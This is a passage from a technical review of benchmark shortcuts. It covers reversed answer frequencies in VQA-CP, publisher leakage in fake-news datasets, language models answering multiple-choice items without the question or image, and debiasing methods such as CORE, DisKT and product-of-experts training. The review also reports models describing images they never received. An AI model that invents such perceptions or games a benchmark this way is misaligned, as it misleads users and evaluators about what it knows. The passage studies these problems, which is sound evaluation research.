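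VQA-CP changed the order of one pair of models, SAN and NMN. SAN was 0.4 points ahead on VQA v2 but 2.5 points behind on VQA-CP v2, and the order also reversed between the first versions of the two datasets. The reversal came from "other" questions, where SAN went from 3.9 points ahead to 4.0 behind. SAN may therefore have done well on these questions partly because it had learned the usual answers better. MCB stayed in first place, and its lead over the simple network doubled to 16.6 points. MCB also used a stronger image-recognition network, which gave it more visual information.

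### How to win by guessing backwards

VQA-CP soon became the standard test for methods meant to reduce reliance on the question. Teney, Kafle and colleagues argued in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that much of the progress on it was illusory. Answers that are common in VQA-CP's training data tend to be rare in its test data, and vice versa, so a method can raise its score by exploiting this reversal without getting better at interpreting images.

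Suppose 90% of the training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", but only 10% of the test questions do. A program that counts the training answers and then guesses in inverse proportion will answer "no" 90% of the time and be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Teney and colleagues tried this on the real test and got 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than any published method in their comparison.

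They also tried some slightly less absurd methods on top of a standard model, BUTD. One discarded the model's first choice and gave its second. Another paired training questions with random images and penalised the model for still favouring the correct answer. The last column of the table gives scores on 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training data, which have the same answer frequencies as the training set.

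| Method | VQA-CP test: all | VQA-CP test: yes/no | VQA-CP test: other | Held-out training data: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Inverted random guesses | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| BUTD, first choice discarded | 40.6% | 82.4% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| BUTD, moderate random-image penalty | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| BUTD, strong random-image penalty | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
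| Learned-Mixin+H, best earlier method | 52.0% | 72.6% | 47.0% | not reported |

The strong penalty set a new overall record, 16.6 points above plain BUTD, but gained only 0.3 points on "other" questions, which are much harder to guess. The moderate penalty gained 2.0 points on those questions and lost less on familiar data, which Teney and colleagues take as a sign of some real improvement. Learned-Mixin+H also gained more overall than on "other" questions, scoring 13 and 3 points above plain BUTD respectively.

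Two common habits made the problem hard to notice. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings by the test score, which favours any setting that happens to reverse the answers. They also checked performance on ordinary data by retraining the method on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly distributed, leaving less to reverse. With the strong penalty, performance fell by 2.7 points on that check but by 10.5 on the held-out examples.

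These experiments show that a higher overall VQA-CP score is poor evidence that a model uses images better, though they don't prove that every earlier method worked by reversal. Teney and colleagues still considered the benchmark useful if researchers also test the same trained model on held-out training data and concentrate on "other" questions. A few papers, including some of Teney's own, had already held out such a set. Teney and colleagues recommended that new benchmarks include several test sets with different kinds and degrees of change, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

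### Fake news and the publisher's style

In 2026, Verma audited ISOT, a popular fake-news collection in which the subject label alone identifies every fake article. The real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Each publisher is therefore an item whose articles all have the same label, and several features of the data reveal the publisher. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

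Removing the obvious clues made little difference. Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, which had put 19% of the test articles in the training data as well. A simple word-counting classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It still reached 0.933 with 543 training articles, 2% of the total, and 0.926 without the thousand most informative words. It relied on words such as "said" and the names of weekdays for Reuters, and "featured image" and "Getty Images" for the websites.

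The subject label, the agency's name and the house style are forms of item label bias because each reveals an article's source. The duplicates are a separate problem, because a model can recall the label of an identical article it saw in training. No way of splitting this collection can fully separate truth from source, since all its real articles come from one publisher.

Verma also compared the best word-counting classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. On the usual random split, DistilBERT did better, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. On Verma's test with new topics, it did worse, with an average precision of 0.871 against 0.948. When the original mix of real and fake articles was restored, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.69 and the simpler model's was 0.94. DistilBERT's average precision was lower than the simpler model's in all five training runs.

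DistilBERT's headline gain disappeared when the test changed, most likely because it had learned the publishers' styles more exactly than the other model had. But Verma tried only one transformer, with standard settings. Neither model had learned much about truth in general. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, both had an AUC of about 0.56 and were less accurate than labeling every claim "real". LIAR's claims average 18 words, against 415 for ISOT's articles, so the difference in length may explain some of that failure.

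### Text length as a shortcut

Article length is the main suspected shortcut in a study of Urdu news. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, on the Ax-to-Grind collection, where fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. The model reached 92.9% accuracy on test articles from the same collection. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, where both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words. The model classified 99.7% of these articles as fake, and since about half were, its accuracy was 50.1%.

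Article length is a shortcut, but it isn't item label bias because it doesn't identify a publisher or any other recurring item. A split that held out whole publishers could leave this shortcut in place. Researchers can detect it by comparing the lengths of real and fake articles, or by training a classifier on word count alone.

Haroon's results are consistent with a model that treats long articles as fake, but they don't establish that it does. In the opposite direction, a model trained on Notri-Fact was 77.3% accurate on Ax-to-Grind, as one might expect if equal lengths had forced it to learn something else. But the collections also differ in subject matter, with more politics in Ax-to-Grind and more cricket and film in Notri-Fact. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words lowered the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922, and Haroon takes this as a sign that the shortcut had inflated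 the original score only slightly. But the cut leaves much of the length clue in place, because a typical real article is still shorter than 50 words and a typical fake one now has exactly 50. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and see whether the model starts to call them real.

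## Can large language models exploit it without training on the benchmark?

Yes. General-purpose language models often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question when researchers hide the question, and they answer many questions about pictures they haven't received. But some of this success comes from knowledge that the benchmarks are meant to test. Removing the questions that models can answer this way usually lowers scores much more than it changes rankings.

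Unlike a knowledge-tracing model, a general-purpose model can't have learned item averages from a benchmark it hasn't trained on. Most test questions also occur only once, so the recurring item is an answer option, or a feature of one such as its wording or letter. The context is the question with any picture or video. A model can reach the right answer without this context in four ways.

If one option states a law correctly and three misstate it, a model that knows the law can choose the right option without seeing the question. A model can also do this when right and wrong options differ in style.

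A large language model may pick up label bias from the prompt. Researchers often put a few solved examples before the test question, and if the answer to every example is C, the model may choose C again.

A model can use general knowledge to identify which answers are usual. Most refrigerators are about the same height, so a model can estimate the height of one in a video it hasn't seen.

Finally, *pretraining*, the model's initial training on huge amounts of text, may have included the test question and its answer. This leakage is different from item label bias, but it can produce the same high score, so researchers have to test for it separately.

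### Choosing an answer without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on three benchmarks with the questions removed, leaving only the answer options. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), all with four options per question. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest lead was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. HellaSwag's right answers were written by people and its wrong ones by a language model, so Llama 2 may have told them apart by style.

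To test for leakage, Balepur and colleagues gave the models each question with either four identical copies of the right answer or blank options. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could beat the baseline, and this happened just once, by a narrow margin. The test would not detect a model that had memorized the answer's wording but not its letter.

The models must also have been comparing options, because on ARC and MMLU they scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four. Sometimes they could also work out the hidden question. In 43 ARC cases, Llama 2 chose the right answer after guessing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those guesses meant the same as the original question.

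A follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), examined this kind of inference in 12 newer models. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and gave no solved examples. Without seeing the question, every model beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't.

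The researchers then read 180 of the models' explanations for ARC. Some models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options, looked for patterns or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues argue that such success is not always a flaw, because the model is using skills the benchmark is meant to test.

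The argument is plausible, but written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers can't rule out leakage. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses the argument to check benchmarks, flagging a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they guess differs from the real one.

### A judges' exam and the limits of filtering

Newer models can score much higher from the options alone on some material. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and was right 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then removed every question it had answered correctly in five or more orders. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku's accuracy was 20.4%, below chance. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5%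 of them correctly without seeing the questions.

Some of a model's score can come from favoring one position. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, largely because A was correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the results. A model that ignores the content of the options must then average exactly 25%. After this correction, GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models were within 3.1 points of chance.

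Tests for recall found no sign that the models had memorised the exam. Copying from statutes doesn't explain the result either, since a program that searched Ukrainian legislation for each option's wording chose correctly only 12.8% of the time. The stronger models probably recognised which option was legally correct. In one question, the right answer says that a child under 14 may carry out "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one has "various" instead of "minor". Such knowledge could widen the lead of the strongest models, but it is also part of what a judges' exam should test. The same method found no effect on LEXam, another legal benchmark, because the options there are references such as "i and iii" that mean nothing without the question.

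### What a model could learn from the options

A general model may miss some patterns in the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options without the questions, then tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, where ten options make chance 10%, it scored 41%. Without this training it scored 23%, so the options contained much information that the untrained model had not used. The trained model also reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have made the right ones easier to spot.

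Chandak and colleagues recommend having models write their own answers, which another model compares with the correct one. They report that this significantly changes the rankings of several models. Writing an answer is harder than choosing one even when the options contain no giveaways, so the changes don't show how much the shortcut affected the rankings.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps the options but has several questions share one pool of them. The pool also holds the right answers to other questions, so a model can no longer succeed just by recognising an option that looks right. With pooled options, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 35.7% to 30.8%. The five models kept their order on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B had led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72.5% to 69.1%,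 but it trailed 51.8% to 59.7% with pooled options. A bigger pool also makes lucky guesses rarer, so these falls don't directly measure the shortcut.

### Nonsense questions with a pattern in the prompt

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) isolated the effect of the prompt with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each had four options, also random words, with the "correct" one chosen at random. Knowledge doesn't help on such questions, so a model should score about 25%.

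The prompt contained five solved examples. In most runs, the researchers moved the correct option to the same position in all the examples and in the test question. A model could then answer correctly by following the pattern, for instance by always choosing B. Across 13 open models, average scores ranged from 40% to 95%. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two that reached 95%, referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Others, such as Qwen3-8B, followed the pattern without mentioning it.

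The researchers then replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes and asked the model to repeat the full text of its chosen option. A separate program matched that text to the closest option. The table compares this format with the lettered one on the nonsense questions and on CommonsenseQA, a real benchmark of everyday reasoning with five options per question. "All orders" is the average over the original order and the runs with moved answers.

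| Model | Nonsense: letters | Nonsense: full text | CommonsenseQA, all orders: letters | CommonsenseQA, all orders: full text | CommonsenseQA, original order: letters | CommonsenseQA, original order: full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% | 86.2% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89.1% | 37.1% | 84.8% | 73.7% | 63.9% | 72.7% |
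| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |

A score of 95% on nonsense shows that a model can find a pattern in the prompt, but the model had nothing else to use. The CommonsenseQA results are better evidence that some models also follow the pattern when they could answer the question properly. With letter labels, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% when the answers were in their original order and up to 94.4% when the researchers moved them.

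The new format changed some rankings on CommonsenseQA. In the averages over all orders, the top four of the 13 models kept their ranks, but Nemotron-3-Nano dropped from fifth to ninth and GPT-OSS-20B from seventh to tenth. In the original order, no model moved more than two places. Ordinary benchmarks don't put every right answer in the same position, so this shortcut probably affects published scores much less than it affects scores on the nonsense questions.

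Some of the drops in score may come from the new format. On GPQA, Nowak and colleagues left the prompt's examples unchanged, but GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 45.6% to 36.7%. The format also doesn't remove every effect of position. On MMLU-Pro, Ministral-3 scored 41.3% in the original order but averaged 27.6% over all orders, even when it had to write out the answer. Nowak and colleagues attribute such differences to a reliance on position, though a model that had seen the published questions in pretraining might also do better in the original order.

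Models can favor certain labels even without solved examples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a preference for short labels, which arises because a model multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens. They adjust for length, then divide each label's probability by its probability when the input is empty or meaningless. This division resembles subtracting a question's average log-odds from a prediction. Over eight text-classification datasets, the full correction raised the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 63.5. It also narrowed the gap between large and small models, so part of that gap had come from label preferences.

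### Answering questions about missing pictures

Earlier networks for answering questions about images learned the usual answers from a training set, but general models can do well on newer benchmarks without one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The prompts didn't mention that anything was missing, and the models often described images they had never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they checked.

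These percentages include lucky guesses. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would give 25%, and if we subtract that from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 45%.

Other benchmarks depend more on the image. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped from 45.2% to 20.4% without images. Open models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic version of the questions in the benchmark introduced by *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

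A model's score on questions it answers without seeing the images doesn't show whether it used general knowledge or patterns peculiar to the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by training a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the test questions. They divided each test set into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested every part. The difference between the model's scores before and after training measures what it learned from the benchmark's own patterns.

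| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | not reported |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | 52.3 |

The GPT-4o scores use a different measure and cover only multiple-choice questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. But they help explain the contrast between VSI-Bench and MMMU. VSI-Bench consists of templated questions about videos of rooms, and "2" is the answer to over half of its counting questions. A model can learn this from other test questions but is unlikely to know it without seeing them. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, GPT-4o did well without images, while Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the test set. General knowledge is therefore the more likely explanation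 for GPT-4o's score on MMMU, although leakage could have the same effect.

A model can also pick up a benchmark's patterns from similar data. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions they generated from VSI-Bench's templates using other videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the video and by 18.8 points when tested without it.

### Do the rankings survive filtering?

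To make VSI-Bench harder to answer without the video, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of its questions, using rules based on answer statistics. The trained video model's score dropped from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. Its lead over the untrained version with video shrank only from 20.4 points to 17.4, but training also raised the score without video by 11.7 points on the filtered questions.

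In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) pooled 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks and had five models answer them without the images. They removed the 40.7% of questions that the models usually got right. They then removed questions that nearly every model could answer with the image and questions with faults such as wrong answer keys, which left 7,262.

After filtering, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro remained the top three. GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. Haiku was one of the five models used for filtering, which may have lowered its rank, but two of the other four rose in the rankings. The fall in scores overstates the effect of the missing-image shortcut, because removing questions that nearly every model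 gets right also lowers scores.

The questions a filter removes depend on the models used to filter. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that, without the video, GPT-5-mini failed on 69.1% of a large set of video questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 75.5%. The share that these two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed was only 55.3%.

Asadi and colleagues therefore removed every question that any of the compared models had answered correctly without the image. The table shows the results for MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM (medical) and MicroVQA (biological).

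| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
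| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

The filter removed 74% to 77% of the questions, but many of those may have needed the image, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). As with the hard examples in language inference, the filtered scores are too low to measure true ability. GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% chance level on MicroVQA.

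After filtering, second and third place swapped on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answering without images had partly inflated the original rankings, but the new gaps are only about five and ten questions, so the swaps could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering, even though it had the lowest score without images on each, so its lead can't come from being better at answering without them.

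## Do debiasing methods make models learn the intended signal?

Some debiasing methods probably do make models learn the intended signal, but a higher score on a balanced or reversed test is seldom proof of it. CORE, a debiasing method for knowledge tracing, removes a question's general difficulty from the prediction after training, and that step can't improve how a model ranks different students on the same question. The evidence is better for methods that change the training, though most of it comes from natural language inference.

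### How CORE works

Cui and colleagues propose CORE (short for "counterfactual reasoning") to counter answer bias. In their causal diagram, the question affects the response both directly and through the student's knowledge, and CORE treats the question's direct effect as the answer bias. The diagram also includes a direct effect of the student on the response, which covers factors such as study habits and lucky guesses.

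Each of the three routes to the response has its own network. A small network receives only the question and outputs a number R_q, and another receives only a summary of the student's history and outputs R_s. The third is an existing model such as DKT or AKT, which combines the two and outputs R_k. The full prediction is

log σ(R_q + R_s + R_k)

where σ turns the sum into the probability of a correct answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy of this prediction plus a second cross-entropy for the question network alone. The second loss pushes R_q towards the log-odds of the question's average, the best prediction available from the question by itself.

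CORE also needs a prediction for a student about whom it has no information. A network can't process a missing input, so a learned constant p stands in for both R_s and R_k. A separate training step adjusts only p, to keep these question-only predictions close to the full ones. At prediction time, CORE subtracts one from the other:

score = log σ(R_q + R_s + R_k) − log σ(R_q + 2p)

The score is the probability of a correct answer given the full input, divided by the probability given only the question, with the logarithm taken of the result.

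The earlier example with one easy and one hard question shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the full prediction is the complete model's, the question network has learned the averages of 0.9 and 0.2 exactly, and p is zero. On the easy question, strong students score log(0.95 / 0.9) = 0.05 and weak students score −0.06. On the hard question, the scores are 0.41 and −0.69. With a cut-off at zero, the model now predicts "correct" for strong students and "incorrect" for weak ones. On the balanced test, its accuracy rises from 50% to 64.8% and its AUC from 0.574 to 0.652, although its four underlying probabilities have not changed. The log-odds correction gives the same accuracy and an AUC of 0.663. On the original answers, CORE's subtraction lowers AUC from 0.891 to 0.588.

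Like the log-odds correction, CORE subtracts the same amount from every student's score on a question, and this subtraction doesn't change within-question AUC. If CORE makes better use of students' histories, the improvement must come from training the three networks together.

### What CORE gained

Cui and colleagues tested CORE on their balanced test sets and removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives AUC, with accuracy in brackets.

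| Model | ASSIST09 | ASSIST17 | EdNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DKT | 0.629 (58.4%) | 0.664 (61.0%) | 0.528 (51.4%) |
| DKT-CORE, no subtraction | 0.675 (62.2%) | 0.687 (61.7%) | 0.554 (52.3%) |
| DKT-CORE, no separate question loss | 0.682 (62.7%) | 0.689 (61.6%) | 0.561 (53.6%) |
| DKT-CORE, p fixed at zero | 0.689 (63.8%) | 0.704 (64.3%) | 0.573 (55.2%) |
| DKT-CORE, complete | 0.692 (64.2%) | 0.711 (65.2%) | 0.576 (55.7%) |

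The version without subtraction achieves almost three quarters of the AUC gain on ASSIST09 and about half on the other two datasets. It still includes the question's direct effect, so this part of the gain can't come from removing that effect at prediction time. Cui and colleagues suggest that the student network helps, since plain DKT has no separate route from student to response. DKT-CORE's input may also help, because it includes an embedding of each question as well as its concepts, while plain DKT may have received only concepts. Knowing which questions a student answered makes the history more informative, and training plain DKT on the same input would show how much this matters.

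The subtraction adds another 1.7 to 2.4 points of AUC and 2.1 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Cui and colleagues don't report results for the log-odds correction on the same trained network. It might well match the subtraction, since both remove the question's average and the correction did slightly better in the two-question example.

Leaving out the separate question loss removes much of the benefit of subtracting, and nearly all of it on ASSIST17. Without that loss, the combined network rather than the question network can learn the question's average, and the subtraction then doesn't remove it. Fixing p at zero lowers performance only slightly, as expected if R_q is already close to the question's log-odds.

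CORE improved stronger models less. It raised DKVMN's AUC by 2.1 points on ASSIST09 and by 1.2 on each of the other datasets. AKT, which already has a difficulty parameter for each question, gained 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 points. Cui and colleagues also found that CORE helped most on questions with the most lopsided answers, where it raised DKT's accuracy on ASSIST09 by 8.6 points. They take this as evidence that CORE works by reducing answer bias. That is plausible, but a correction applied after training would also have its largest effect on those questions.

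Cui and colleagues give no standard-test scores for CORE. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias*, tested a version of CORE built on AKT on 11 ordinary datasets. Its AUC was lower than AKT's on every one, by 0.8 to 5.7 points (2.7 on average). They say it sacrifices performance for interpretability, but a simpler explanation is that the subtraction removes question difficulty, which helps to predict ordinary answers. The loss is much smaller than in the two-question example, so the subtraction may have removed only part of the difficulty.

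### The same subtraction for questions about images

The design of CORE closely follows CF-VQA, a method for answering questions about images that Niu, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual VQA* (2020). CF-VQA also has three networks, for the question, the image and the two together, and subtracts the question's direct effect. Niu and colleagues argue that a question contains useful context as well as bias. For example, a method should still use "what color" to narrow the answer to colours, but discard the tendency to answer "yellow" for every banana.

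CF-VQA was tested on VQA-CP, where answers that are common in training are rare in the test set. For the base model BUTD, the table separates the effect of training with three networks from the effect of the subtraction. In the middle row, only the combined network gives the answer.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 37.7% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Three networks in training, no subtraction | 47.3% | 72.3% | 12.5% | 43.7% |
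| CF-VQA | 53.6% | 91.2% | 13.0% | 45.0% |

CF-VQA's subtraction added 19 points on yes/no questions. Inverted random guesses already get 83% of those right, so most of CF-VQA's gain is weak evidence of better image understanding. The three-point gain on "other" questions is more encouraging, but two of those points came before the subtraction, which added only about one.

Niu and colleagues also retrained the method on VQA v2, where BUTD's accuracy stayed at 63.5%, and concluded that CF-VQA does not over-correct. This check is lenient, as it was for earlier methods, because VQA v2 has less bias to subtract. They also tested on examples with the same answer frequencies as the VQA-CP training data. The version with the best VQA-CP test score, 55.1%, got 57.9% of these right, while the version with the worst test score, 49.7%, got 65.5%. The two versions use different base models, but the results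 suggest that some of the higher test score was gained by losing accuracy on examples with familiar answer frequencies.

### DisKT and a different meaning of "bias"

Zhou and colleagues' own method, DisKT, addresses *cognitive bias*, their term for models overestimating weak students and underestimating strong ones. They trace this to each student's uneven record across concepts, such as 90% right on addition and 30% on fractions. That record is part of the context, so cognitive bias isn't item label bias. But they also present some evidence about items, showing that DKT gave high predictions on concepts that most students get right, even when the student then answered incorrectly. A model with accurate probabilities would also sometimes give a high prediction before an incorrect answer.

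DisKT encodes a student's full history, the correct answers alone, and the incorrect answers alone as vectors H, H⁺ and H⁻. It then computes H − (H⁺ + H⁻) to remove the presumed effect of the uneven record. An attention layer gives less weight to answers that look like lucky guesses on hard concepts or slips on easy ones. The final layers receive H − (H⁺ + H⁻), adjusted for difficulty, along with H⁺ − H⁻ and the question's embedding. Unlike CORE, DisKT subtracts inside the network during both training and prediction, and its final layers can still use the question's average.

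DisKT had the highest AUC of 17 models on all 11 datasets. On ASSISTments2009, its AUC was 0.792, compared with 0.771 for the next-best model. On EdNet, the figures were 0.738 and 0.705. These are ordinary tests, so the gains could come from better use of histories or from better estimates of question difficulty. Zhou and colleagues don't report within-question scores that would distinguish between these explanations.

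Zhou and colleagues also made three datasets from EdNet according to the share of correct answers: below 60%, 60% to 80%, and at least 80%. They trained models on the highest group and tested them on the lowest, then did the reverse. Some other models fell to an AUC of about 0.5, while DisKT stayed above 0.6. Without its subtraction, DisKT dropped well below 0.6. This is better evidence that DisKT learned something that remains useful when success rates change. But they describe the highest group as simple questions, so the test may also have introduced questions that were absent from training. A model that handled new questions better would then have an advantage unrelated to bias.

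### Training beside a biased partner

In language inference, a common approach is to train the main model together with a deliberately limited partner. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed it at about the same time. They first train the partner on only the features they suspect, such as the hypothesis without the premise, and then freeze it. If the partner gives label y the probability b(y) and the main model gives it p(y), the combined prediction is

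combined(y) ∝ p(y) × b(y)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a *product of experts*. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction accurate, and at test time the main model works alone.

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them, which with two labels is the same as adding their log-odds. If the partner model were a table of question averages, the ideal main model would give the same output as an ordinary model after the log-odds correction. A product of experts can improve on the correction only if it helps the network learn something that ordinary training misses.

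Training the main model with a partner that captures the item bias could help it learn the intended signal by changing the gradient. On a question that 90 of 100 students answer correctly, an untrained main model predicts 0.5, but the partner raises the combined prediction to 0.9. The errors on the correct and incorrect answers then cancel from the first training step, so the main model can improve only by using the students' histories. But as He and colleagues point out, the main model learns nothing from an example whose label the partner already predicts with certainty. The method therefore reduces the effective amount of training data.

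Clark and colleagues tested the method on a bias they had created. They began each MNLI hypothesis with a code word that matched the label 80% of the time, then tested on data with random code words. An ordinary model was right 69.4% of the time and a product of experts 76.3%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on random code words. The method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the code word. On data with the original bias, it was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the ordinary model.

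The product formula assumes that, once the label is known, the suspected features carry no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second word that showed whether the code word was reliable. When the code word was unreliable, the main model learned to offset the bias-only model's prediction. Used alone, the main model then gave the label suggested by the code word an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the correct 33%. A variant that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example avoided this problem and was 75.8% accurate, compared with 71.9% for the plain product.

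He and colleagues measured how much debiasing lowers accuracy on the standard MNLI test for three models and several partner models. They also tested on HANS, a challenge set in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor." Models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment fail on such pairs. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, followed by the F1 score for non-entailment on HANS pairs with reordered words.

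| Model | Ordinary training | Hypothesis-only partner | Partner with word-overlap features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5%, 8 | 84.3%, 80 | 81.7%, 71 |
| ESIM | 78.1%, 3 | 75.0%, 11 | 68.9%, 20 |
| DAM | 72.2%, 1 | 68.6%, 2 | 58.8%, 27 |

BERT gained most on HANS and lost least on MNLI. Its F1 for entailment rose from 67 to 85 with the hypothesis-only partner, so the gain didn't come only from predicting "not entailed" more often. But ordinary BERT may already have ranked the pairs fairly well, with its threshold in the wrong place. Measuring AUC on HANS would help settle this. Clark and colleagues also found that BERT's HANS results varied a lot between runs, and they reported a smaller gain, from 62.4% to 67.9% accuracy.

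Deleting the training examples that a word-based partner model got right took DAM from nearly always predicting entailment on HANS to almost never predicting it, so DAM had replaced one simple rule with the opposite one.

### What debiased models still encode

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tests whether debiasing a model against a shortcut makes the shortcut harder to find in the model's internal vectors. It uses *probes*, simple classifiers that receive only a trained model's internal vector for each sentence pair. One probe predicts whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and another predicts whether the hypothesis contains a negative word. Each probe's score measures how much the vector shortens a coded message that lists the right answers. A score of 1 means that the vector doesn't help,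 and higher scores mean that the property is easier to read from it.

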